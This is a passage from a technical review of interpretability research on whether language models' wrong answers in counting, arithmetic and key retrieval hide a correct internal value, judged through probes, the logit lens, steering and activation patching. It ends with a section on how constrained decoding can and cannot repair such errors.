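A gradual loss of accuracy as lists get longer doesn't easily explain this. Splitting items into more tokens doesn't seem to be the problem either. The random strings took about four times as many tokens as the common words, but every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. They may be easier to count because each string is distinctive.

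The patterns can vary within a model family. Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than Gemma 2 27B, gives the same mid-range number for many of the longer lists, so it is right by accident on some odd lengths.

Ait Hou and colleagues then fitted probes to the hidden state at the answer position, using 520 lists of common words. The probe gave the right count for 85 to 96 per cent of the lists that a model had answered wrongly, depending on the model. Always guessing the most frequent true count among those lists would score 11 to 26 per cent, and probes trained on shuffled counts scored about 7 per cent.

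These controls show that the hidden state distinguishes the lists by length even when the answer is wrong, but they don't remove the confound in Venkatesh's study. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues print, each common word is one token, so the number of items again matches the number of tokens. They mention applying the probe from Qwen2.5-32B to the other kinds of list, where items take several tokens. That test would help separate item count from token count, but they give no numerical result for it.

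The probe also failed outside its training range. After training on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. A probe trained on every length except one between 11 and 14 got the missing length right more than 70 per cent of the time. The representation the probe reads, whether of the count or the position, doesn't continue along a straight line to larger numbers.

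### Changing activations without retraining

If Qwen and Gemma make the same error for the same reason, the same intervention should help both. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward component by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. They used lists of 11, 13 or 15 common words that the models had counted wrongly.

They split the failures in half at random, chose the layer where the change corrected the most failures in one half, and tested that layer on the other half. Over 20 such splits, the change corrected 20 per cent of failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B.

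An earlier trial shows why the split matters. It used only eight failures from each model and chose the best layer on those same eight. The change seemed to correct six in Qwen2.5-32B and about 69 per cent in Gemma, but most of the apparent success in Gemma came from picking the layer that happened to suit those examples.

Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right, so it is not a useful repair. Ait Hou and colleagues also failed to predict where it would work. They expected almost no effect in Mistral-Small-24B because that model's wrong answers were spread over many numbers, but the change corrected 28 per cent of its failures.

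A second intervention, steering, adds a vector to the hidden state. Ait Hou and colleagues calculated the average hidden state for each count, then added the difference between the averages for the true count and the model's wrong answer. At its best setting, steering corrected 33 per cent of failures in Qwen2.5-32B, 43 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 28 per cent in Gemma.

So all three models respond to changes in the part of the hidden state that varies with the count. But the experimenter has to know the right answer to choose the vector, and steering also makes some correct answers wrong. In Gemma, it reduced accuracy on a sample of correctly answered lists from 100 to 35 per cent.

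A direction that a probe finds may have less influence than these averages. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to count records scattered through about 10,000 tokens of text. A probe predicted the running count at each record with an R² of 0.91. But in a test on ten prompts, moving the hidden state along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer.

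The hidden states also tracked the count less precisely than the high R² suggests. When Shan and colleagues assigned each hidden state to the count with the nearest average, they got the exact running count only 46 per cent of the time. This is consistent with an R² of 0.91, which means a typical error of almost 1 if the counts from 1 to 10 are equally common.

Garcia's probe was far more precise in the same model on shorter passages, so the kind of failure may depend on the task. Qwen3-8B can have the exact count in a short passage and fail to write it, but it may never form an exact count in a long one. The failure on long passages would then be at least partly computational.

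### Late overwriting or a misaligned output head

If late layers overwrite the right answer, it should rank first at some earlier layer and then drop, whereas it should rarely rank first at any layer if the output head is misaligned with the model's representation of the count.

Qwen3-8B shows little sign of overwriting. Garcia used the logit lens at the last position and compared only the numbers from 1 to 20. The correct number scored highest in 41.6 per cent of prompts at layer 26, the best layer, and in 38.6 per cent at the final layer, a net drop of only 3 percentage points over the last nine layers. Some information about the count therefore does reach the output head.

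The evidence for overwriting is better in Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B. These models can get the second digit of a number wrong, as when Qwen2.5-32B writes 12 instead of 11. Ait Hou and colleagues supplied the first digit and tracked the model's prediction of the second across layers. On the failures they sampled, the correct digit was ahead in the middle layers but fell behind in the late ones. But reversing a late feed-forward component had only a small effect, especially in Gemma, which suggests that no single component is responsible.

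A misaligned output head is a poor general explanation for the small Llama models' errors. Llama-3.2-1B uses the same output head for ten apples and for ten different words, yet it writes "10" only for the different words. The explanation could still work if the model encodes the count differently in the two prompts. Garcia found something like this in Qwen3-8B, where the count directions for artificial and natural-language prompts were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.114. Measuring the count directions in Llama-3.2-1B would test the idea. If it is right, the direction for different words should line up with the output head better than the direction for apples does.

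The two faults could also occur together. A late layer may push the output toward a default number, and the model may write that number because the count has so little effect on the logits. Removing the layer would then lead to another wrong answer, as it did in Llama-3.2-1B, while retraining could still help by strengthening the count's effect. None of the three studies tests this combination.

A model with either fault can still write the right number when the prompt changes the task. Ait Hou and colleagues asked three of their models to list the items one by one before giving the total. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B then got at least 98 per cent right on both odd and even lengths, and OLMo 2 32B got 97 per cent right on odd lengths and 100 per cent right on even ones.

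## What it takes to show that the model had the answer

The calendar and counting studies both reason from hidden states to a diagnosis. A model writes a wrong answer, a researcher finds the right value in its hidden states, and the failure counts as representational. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher can decode the correct value from the hidden state.
2. The decoding method did not compute that value itself from the numbers in the question.
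3. The model's later layers can use the value in the form in which the state holds it.
4. So the model had the answer and lost it afterwards.

A high probe score shows only that the probe can recover the answer from the model's activations. If the probe did the calculation itself, the model may never have formed the value, in which case the failure is computational. If the later layers can't use what the probe reads, the value may be a by-product with no effect on the model's output.

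### Information about the answer is always there

In one sense, any hidden state that still contains the question also contains the answer, because the sum of 327 and 471 depends on nothing else. Information theory makes this precise with mutual information, written I(V; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about a value V. If V is the correct answer, then:

I(V; prompt) ≥ I(V; hidden states) ≥ I(V; written answer)

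Each stage works only from the one before it, so it can lose information about V but can't add any. A model that makes unpredictable mistakes has lost some of that information by the time it writes its answer, whether it added the numbers correctly and then miswrote the total or never added them at all.

A useful question is how much computation is still needed to get the answer from the model's internal state. If the state encodes 798, a probe only has to read it, but if the state encodes 327 and 471 separately, the probe still has to add them. Researchers prefer simple probes because they can do little computation themselves, though even a linear probe can do a simple addition.

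### Reading a digit that the model gets wrong

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents the correct sum internally when it writes a wrong one. They gave it additions such as "327+471", with totals below 1,000, and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occur. They used probes to predict only that digit from the hidden state. Their data consisted of 800 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly, and they kept 30 per cent of the questions for testing.

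Ordinary linear regression did poorly in every layer. A circular probe, which finds two directions w₁ and w₂ and turns the readings along them into an angle, did much better:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

digit = 10 × θ / 360°

The probe treats its two readings as the coordinates of a point and uses atan2 to find that point's angle. The ten digits divide the circle equally, so each takes up 36° and an angle of 252° means 7. In the last few layers, this probe, a ten-way classifier and a small neural network all identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92 per cent accuracy. When Sun and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe to identify the correct digit instead, accuracy again passed 90 per cent.

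That score covers right and wrong answers together. If the probe made no mistakes where the model was right, an overall accuracy of 90 per cent would mean only 80 per cent where the model was wrong. Guessing among all the digits is also too low a baseline. The hundreds digit of 327 + 471 must be 7 or 8, depending on whether 27 and 71 add up to 100 or more. A probe that detected only the 3 and the 4 could be right half the time by choosing between 7 and 8 at random.

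Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe scored highly because it was reading a result that the model had computed, or because it was reading the operands and had learned to add them. They trained small neural networks to read the operands at layer 5 of 26, and these recovered each digit with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have found the answer at layer 5 too, but the correct digit became readable only in much later layers.

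This counts against the possibility that the probe can add numbers stored in any form. But later layers might still rearrange the operands into a form that is easier to add. If layer 5 stores the two numbers nonlinearly and layer 20 stores each along a straight line, a simple probe could add them only at layer 20, even though the network hasn't added them at either layer.

Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the state contains "partial, noisy information" about the result than a clean copy of it. On their view, the probe learns to refine this information, while the model fails to decode it fully. The probe has an advantage because it is trained on the right answers. Suppose that, for sums close to a carry, the state regularly contains slightly stronger evidence for 8 than for the correct 7. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples can learn to correct for this bias, but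 the evidence in the state still favours the wrong digit, so it would be a stretch to say that the model had the answer.

The results also give no sign that the model had the right digit and lost it later. The correct digit and the digit the model writes become readable over the same layers. If a late layer had overwritten a finished answer, the correct digit should be easiest to read before that layer.

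Sun and colleagues also trained a detector to predict from the hidden state whether the model's digit would be wrong, and applied it to 685 additions within worked solutions to word problems. It correctly flagged 178 errors. When prompted to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of these errors (11.8 per cent). It does not seem to have had a usable right answer readily available, though redoing a step starts a new calculation and so doesn't test the original hidden state.

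### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe has weights of its own, and with enough of them it can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. If "cat" gets the label 3, it has that label in every sentence. Nothing about the language connects "cat" with 3, so the probe has to memorise the pairing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses their measure:

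selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. A probe that scores 93 per cent and 40 per cent on the same tasks has a selectivity of 53 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

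*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this measure on the grounds that a control task may be trivial, since the best way to solve it is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so subtracting it removes more than the probe's own contribution.

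A simpler check is to shuffle the labels among the training examples, refit the probe and test it on examples with their real labels. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), this tests whether the score depends on the match between labels and hidden states, not just on how common each label is or on the fitting procedure.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used shuffled labels to check probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. A probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 over all layers with shuffled labels. But the best single layer reached 0.622 with shuffled labels, so reporting only the best layer can make a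 meaningless probe look moderately good.

Neither check shows whether the model or the probe did the arithmetic. Shuffling breaks the answer's link to the operands as well as its link to any result in the state, so a probe that adds 327 and 471 itself would also fall to chance. So would a probe that reads position instead of a count.

To rule out such shortcuts, researchers need a baseline that uses the question but not the model's result. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains a second classifier on short strings of characters from the question's text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits the same probe to a different model. The probe predicted, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87, which prompts would draw divergent responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. It still reached 0.72 when fitted to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which never gave such responses.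 Much of the score therefore came from features of the prompts that any competent model would represent.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a model would write the correct conclusion to a logic problem. Before the model began to write, four simple measures of the problem's difficulty, including its length and number of premises, predicted this better than any probe of the hidden states. An error detector for addition could similarly be detecting which sums need a carry.

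A good control for the sums in Gemma would be a quantity that is about as easy to compute from the operands but that the model has no reason to compute, such as the first digit of their difference. If the probe decoded the sum much more accurately than the difference, arithmetic done by the probe itself would be unlikely to explain the gap.

### A word the model has read but doesn't repeat

A probe can't be doing the arithmetic itself if the task involves none. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which the prompt determines the answer but the model gives a different one. A typical prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats "banana" a dozen times. In a second task, one key receives several values in turn and the question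 asks for the first.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had to pick the right word out of about 50, so guessing would score 2 per cent. The probe's scores cover only cases where the model named a wrong word from the list.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
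| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues emphasise the 73.9 per cent figure, but it is by far the highest of the four scores. In the other three conditions, the probe failed on most of the wrong answers. These scores come from the last layer. At a middle layer, the probe reached only 8.3 per cent in the easiest condition.

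They also compare the probe with guessing rather than with a probe trained on shuffled words. Shuffling would probably change little here, since 73.9 per cent is so far above the 2 per cent expected from guessing. A more serious problem is that the question in the two-key template always concerns KEY1, so the right word is always the one that the filler doesn't repeat. A probe could succeed by detecting which other word appeared in the prompt, even if the state did not record that this word belonged to KEY1. Asking for KEY2 in half of the prompts would test this.

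Karim and colleagues also express the gap as mutual information. In the easiest condition, they estimate at least 0.45 nats (a unit of information) for the model's own choice among the words and about 2.32 for the probe, out of a possible 3.9. They treat the probe estimate as only a rough guide. Such a gap shows that the output loses information, but not that the later layers could have used that information.

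Karim and colleagues' most striking repair was to restate the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently answer when the word is nearby. But each restatement supplies a new copy of the answer, so the repair can't show that the original copy had reached the last position. They designed two controls, one with an irrelevant statement and one with the wrong word, but report results only for the correct restatement.

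### When the donor run supplies the answer

Interventions can show whether a model uses a value, but their results also need careful interpretation. One option is to remove the direction a probe has found and see whether the answer changes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. One reason, suggested by Yudin's experiments on months, is that a model may keep several copies of the same sum.

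Activation patching avoids that problem, but what it shows depends on which run the copied values come from. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses it to study why a model can solve a calculation in one format and fail in another. Llama-3-8B got 96.9 per cent of 2,520 multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75.4 per cent when they were written as plain arithmetic and 65.3 per cent when they were written as word problems.

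For each format, they ranked the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. They then took calculations the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

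Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the wrong activations in it. The experiment supports the shared circuit, but it doesn't show that the failed run had the answer. The donor run had already done the same calculation correctly, so the copied neurons probably contained the result.

Two of their other findings suggest that patching the shared neurons is much like writing the answer into the failed run. When they classified what these neurons respond to in plain addition, about 79 per cent of the labels concerned the result, such as its digits or size, and most of the rest concerned the operands. A probe could also decode the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, and most of the layers they copied from come after layer 19.

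A mismatched donor would give clearer evidence. If activations from 12 + 30 make the model write 42 in reply to a different sum, the answer is coming from the donor. Naganna and colleagues included this condition in their design, but their discussion of the results covers only matched donors and random neurons. The recovery does show that the rest of the network can write the right number once these neurons have the right activations. So the fault must be in those neurons or earlier in the network, which fits a computational failure at least as well as a representational one.

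Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested a related method. They had models reason in writing on 25 tasks, then copied the hidden state at each token of the reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 17 per cent of these states led to the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt towards the resulting vector. This raised accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for written reasoning.

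But they used the correct answer to decide which states were successful. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the resulting direction might only make the model write "yes". When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent, as we would expect if each direction mainly encoded the answer to its own question.

The calendar study copied activations in the opposite direction, from months questions that the model had got wrong into an addition prompt. The model then wrote the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. The addition prompt contained neither the month nor the number of months to add, so the sum had to come from the failed run.

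### Wrong answers with no right value behind them

In other failures, the right value seems never to form. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two open models much larger than most in this field, DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion weights and Kimi K2 with about a trillion. One task was to add two atomic numbers, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", where the answer is 74 + 6 = 80. The models had to answer without written reasoning, but the prompt included filler, such as ten dots, before the answer. The dots mean nothing, but each gives the model another position at which to compute.

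Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the dots and combined the scores across positions and the second half of the layers. The table shows how often the correct values were among the highest-scoring numbers.

| Model and answers | Both atomic numbers in the top two | Sum in the top two | Sum in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 244 right | 34.0% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, 756 wrong | 55.4% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
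| Kimi K2, 330 right | 72.4% | 11.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2, 670 wrong | 81.8% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

The two atomic numbers were easier to find when the models answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, because the sum was almost absent and so did not displace them from the top places. If DeepSeek V3 had formed the sum as visibly in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the sum should have been in the top ten about 54 per cent of the time, not 15. So the model could have formed the sum in that way in at most about 28 per cent of its wrong answers (15.3 / 54.1). In most of these failures, the model had the two atomic numbers but had not added them, which makes the failures computational with respect to the sum.

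A further experiment confirmed that the model uses the atomic numbers it stores at the dots. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that differed only in the first element, then replaced what attention stores at the dots in one question with what it stores there in the other. Doing this at all 53 dots moved the other question's answer up 70 places in the ranking of next tokens. Doing it at only the 12 dots where the first atomic number was readable moved the answer up 65 places.

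The main weakness is that the logit lens could have missed a sum that was there, as it missed many of the animal counts in Qwen3-8B. Training a probe to find the sum would not easily show whether the model had computed it, because both atomic numbers are so readable that the probe might add them itself. Patching activations from the wrong answers into a plain addition prompt would be a better test.

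Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe a computational failure in small networks that they trained to multiply four-digit numbers. To multiply by hand, we work from the last digit to the first and keep a running sum. At each position k, counting from zero:

running sum = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, which equals 4, so the product is 408.

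Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on multiplication questions and answers alone. It got fewer than 1 per cent of the products right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. A network of the same size reached 100 per cent when its training examples at first included written steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time. When they fitted linear probes for the running sum at the same point in both networks, the probes' error was much larger in the network that failed.

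A failed probe is usually weak evidence, because the value may be in a form that the probe can't read, just as linear regression couldn't read the digits in Gemma. Here the successful network provides a positive control, since the same kind of probe works on the same architecture. The failing network's behaviour also fits the probe result, because changing a digit early in the question had little effect on the middle digits of the answer, which should have depended on it.

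Bai and colleagues then added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing the running sum, and accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Without that objective, even a 12-layer network stayed at about 1 per cent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure of ordinary training to writing the digits in a single line, and reports that 321 weights are enough when the layout is two-dimensional. The two papers disagree about why the running sum is hard to learn, but their disagreement is not evidence that the failed network represented it.

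### What each kind of evidence supports

The table ranks four kinds of evidence that a model had the right value when it answered wrongly, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that reads the value | A formula fitted to the right answers can recover the value from the state | The probe may have memorised examples, combined the operands or read something that varies with the value |
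| A probe with controls | With shuffled labels, the score is not an artefact of fitting; with a baseline that has only the question, the state adds something to the question | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| The logit lens | The value is in a form that the output head can read | The value may have no effect on the answer |
| Patching from the failed run into a task that expresses the value | The failed run held the value in a form that the model's later layers can turn into text | The later layers may treat the value differently in the original task |

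A logit lens result is stronger evidence that the model had the answer than a controlled probe result, because the lens has no fitted weights and so can't learn to do the addition itself. This applies only to positive results.

Of the studies of wrong answers described so far, only the one on months, weekdays and hours has the strongest kind of evidence. Such evidence requires copying a state from the run that failed into a prompt that does not contain the operands. The experiment should also report separate success rates for states from wrong answers and states from correct answers, since a patch can fail even when the value is present.

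## How constrained decoding works and which errors it can correct

After the model scores the possible next tokens, constrained decoding blocks those that would break a required format. It can therefore correct an error only if the model already scores the right answer above the other answers the format permits.

### From a format to a list of allowed tokens

A developer first describes the format as a regular expression (a pattern for strings), a grammar, or a schema, which lists a record's fields and the type of value each may hold. Software then compiles the description into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to another as it reads characters.

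Suppose the format accepts only positive whole numbers in octal (base 8). The pattern is one digit from 1 to 7, followed by any number of digits from 0 to 7. The automaton needs only three states.

| Current state | What may come next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A digit from 1 to 7 | In the number |
| In the number | A digit from 0 to 7 | In the number |
| In the number | The end of the text | Finished |

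No rule covers a 9, so the software blocks it everywhere. Many tokens contain several characters, which the software runs through the automaton one at a time. From the start state, the token "13" gets through, while "19" fails at its second character. The tokens that get through make up V, the set of allowed tokens for that state.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't match brackets nested arbitrarily deep. Programming languages need a parser that also tracks what is still open. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a grammar for operations on binary numbers. Once a model has written "(bv", the only operators it can still complete are bvand, bvlshr and bvor, so the next token must begin with "a", "l" or "o".

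Constrained decoding adds little time with current software. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two widely used programs on 14 schemas. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed writing by less than 4 per cent. Outlines took 2 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, depending on the model, and slowed writing by 9 to 13 per cent on four of the five models.

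Constrained decoding works with greedy decoding or sampling, but the software needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that, for this reason, outside users could not apply it to OpenAI's models. OpenAI now offers constrained output as a built-in feature (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, *The Format Tax*, 2026).

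Masking guarantees that the text written so far can still become valid, but the model may reach a length limit before it finishes, and the truncated output can then break the format.

### Why the right token must already lead

To block a token, the software sets its logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to one again:

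p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in V), if v is in V

p′(v) = 0, if v is not in V

After applying the mask, the decoder divides every allowed token's probability by the same total. A token that was twice as likely as another allowed token still is, so the order of the allowed tokens doesn't change. Under greedy decoding, constraining a one-token answer therefore produces the right answer exactly when the right token was already more likely than every other allowed token.

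Two invented cases show the difference. Both use the question of which month comes six months after August, with a mask that allows only month names. In the first case, the remaining 0.05 probability belongs to tokens that are not month names.

| Next token | Case 1, no mask | Case 1, mask | Case 2, no mask | Case 2, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| February | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
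| March | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In the first case, the model would have written "14" without the mask. The mask removes that option, and the model writes February because it already ranked above March. In the second case, greedy decoding gives March with or without the mask.

With sampling, the mask can correct some errors in the second case, because it raises the chance of drawing February, the correct answer, from 30 to 43 per cent. But it raises the chance of drawing March, the wrong month, by the same factor, to 57 per cent. Without the mask, 30 per cent of answers would be "14", which any program could reject because it isn't a month. The mask replaces some of these detectable errors with March, which the same check would accept.

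The condition is the same for computational and representational failures. A mask can also produce the correct answer by luck when the model has no information about the answer, especially if the format permits only a few answers.

### A wrong value in valid notation

Whether constrained decoding corrects a wrong answer can depend on whether that answer happens to look valid. For example, suppose a model has to add two octal digits and write the sum in octal, but tends to write it in decimal.

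5 + 4 is nine, which is written "11" in octal. The model's decimal answer, "9", is not an octal digit, so the mask blocks it. The model then writes its highest-ranked allowed token, which may not be "11".

The sum of 5 and 6 is eleven, which is written as 13 in octal. If the model writes the decimal "11" instead, the mask allows it because "11" is also a valid octal numeral, although in octal it means nine. No rule about notation can distinguish this wrong answer from a correct "11" in decimal, because the two strings are identical.

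Octal and decimal give different answers for 28 of the 64 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 7, those with a sum of eight or more. A model that always answered in decimal would get all 28 wrong. The mask would block the 13 answers of "8" or "9" and accept the other 15, which range from "10" to "14".

### Counting with only digits allowed

Garcia's digit-restricted tests of Qwen3-8B check the ranking condition directly, because picking the top token among the digits 1 to 9 is equivalent to greedy decoding with a mask. The table shows the animal-counting result alongside results from two other tasks.

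| Task | Right, whole vocabulary | Right, digits only |
|---|---|---|
| Counting animals in a passage | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Counting items in a list | 0% | 57.7% |
| Adding two small numbers | 88.7% | 93.3% |

The same mask has very different effects on the list and animal tasks. In both, the right digit never had the highest score in the whole vocabulary. On the list task, it outscored the other eight digits more than half the time, so removing all other tokens was often enough to correct the answer. On the animal task it seldom did, which Garcia attributes to the geometry of the output head. On the addition task, the right digit usually had the highest score already, so the mask had few errors to correct.

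For animals, the restricted model got about 82 of 600 prompts right (14 per cent), while guessing would give about 67 (11 per cent). Applying the mask while the model generated text gave a similar score of 14.2 per cent. The restricted model scored 26.8 per cent on another set of prompts, but most of its answers were still wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, did no better, scoring 11.0 per cent with only digits allowed.

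In Venkatesh's repeated-word test, the wrong "8" and the right "10" are both whole numbers, so a mask that allows any whole number does not correct the error. A mask that blocked "8" and allowed "10" would, but whoever wrote it would have to know how many words were in the list.

### Which errors a schema can repair

Schemas for structured data specify much more than a set of digits, and enforcing them eliminates some errors. Chavan tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing instructions for another program. Without constraints, four of the models broke the schema on one to three tasks each. When either Outlines or XGrammar enforced the schema, all five models followed it on every task.

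The receipt task is the clearest example of a repair. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, either as "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign, where the schema required a number. The constraint blocks the opening quotation mark, so the model has to start a number. Under it, both models wrote the correct prices, and their content scores rose from zero to full marks. A mask could fix these format violations because the models had the right values but used the wrong notation.

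Another task required two actions, searching the web and sending an email. Qwen3-0.6B output only the search, with or without constrained decoding. The schema allowed a list of one or more actions, so the incomplete answer was valid.

A stricter schema could require two actions, but it would not supply sensible content for the second. Although Llama-3.2-1B did produce both actions under XGrammar, the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In this case, which Chavan calls a "hollow rescue", the model still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parts were present.

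Chavan wrote the 14 tasks by hand, so the results illustrate the kinds of error better than they measure how common each kind is. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) is broader. In its main test, all 21 models passed the check for JSON, a standard format for structured data, more than 84 per cent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 per cent of the values right. On a smaller set of 115 audio-based tasks, enforcing the schema changed the value accuracy of three models, including GPT-5.4, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

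### Function calls in diffusion models

The best positive evidence comes from a different type of language model, the diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several positions at each step, in no fixed order. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, July 2026) showed how to constrain such models exactly at each step.

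Masking each position separately doesn't work when a model fills several positions at once. Suppose the format accepts a two-character decimal number, so that "1." and ".1" are both valid. The mask then allows a full stop in either position, so the model could choose one for both and write "..", which is not a number.

Dang and Ermon instead use the automaton to consider whole sequences. At each step, the model gives every position its own probabilities, written p_i below, and their method samples a complete sequence x from:

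p(x | valid) ∝ p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_L(x_L), if the automaton accepts x, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and L is the number of positions. The software keeps the tokens at some positions, turns the others back into blanks, and repeats the process until no blanks are left.

One of their tests uses the live section of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available functions, and has to write the call that fulfils the request. A call looks like {"name": "get_weather", "location": "NYC"} in JSON and get_weather(location="NYC") in Python. The table gives results for two open models under greedy decoding.

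| Model and format | Valid, no constraint | Right, no constraint | Right, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JSON | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Dream-7B, Python | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 89.5% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, Python | 74.5% | 50.3% | 64.0% |

Switching from JSON to Python lowered Dream's score by 41.5 percentage points without constraints and by 1.8 points with them. LLaDA's score fell by 9.3 points without constraints and by 1.6 with them. Dang and Ermon conclude that the models can identify which function to call but have trouble formatting the call. Most of the extra errors in Python were therefore representational.

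The constraint corrects punctuation, but it also prevents some mistakes about content. It is built from the function descriptions, so it rules out functions and arguments that don't exist. The prompt already contained that information, but without the constraint a model could still invent an argument.

Part of the gain also comes from a change in the order in which the model fills in tokens. Diffusion models first keep the tokens they are most confident about, and Dang and Ermon recalculated this confidence under the constraint. With the original confidence scores, Dream reached 61.5 per cent in Python instead of 69.7, so removing invalid sequences accounts for 39.1 of the 47.3 points gained. The other 8.2 points may not carry over to models that write from left to right, because those models don't choose the order.

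Constraints helped even more when the software sampled tokens instead of taking the most likely ones. With sampling, Dream's unconstrained accuracy in JSON fell to 22.3 per cent, because only 31.2 per cent of its outputs were valid. Constraints raised its accuracy to 69.0 per cent. On a sample of 200 function-calling problems, the fastest version of the method added about 4 per cent to the running time.

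### When a valid output is still wrong

The same method performs very differently across Dang and Ermon's other tasks. If every invalid output were a right answer in the wrong format, constraints would make all of them correct. The last column below shows how close each task came to this, as the gain in accuracy divided by the share of outputs that were invalid before constraints were applied. All figures are for Dream under greedy decoding.

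| Task | Valid, no constraint | Right, no constraint | Right, with constraint | Gain per 100 invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% | 100 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% | 90 |
| Function calls in Python | 36.0% | 22.4% | 69.7% | 74 |
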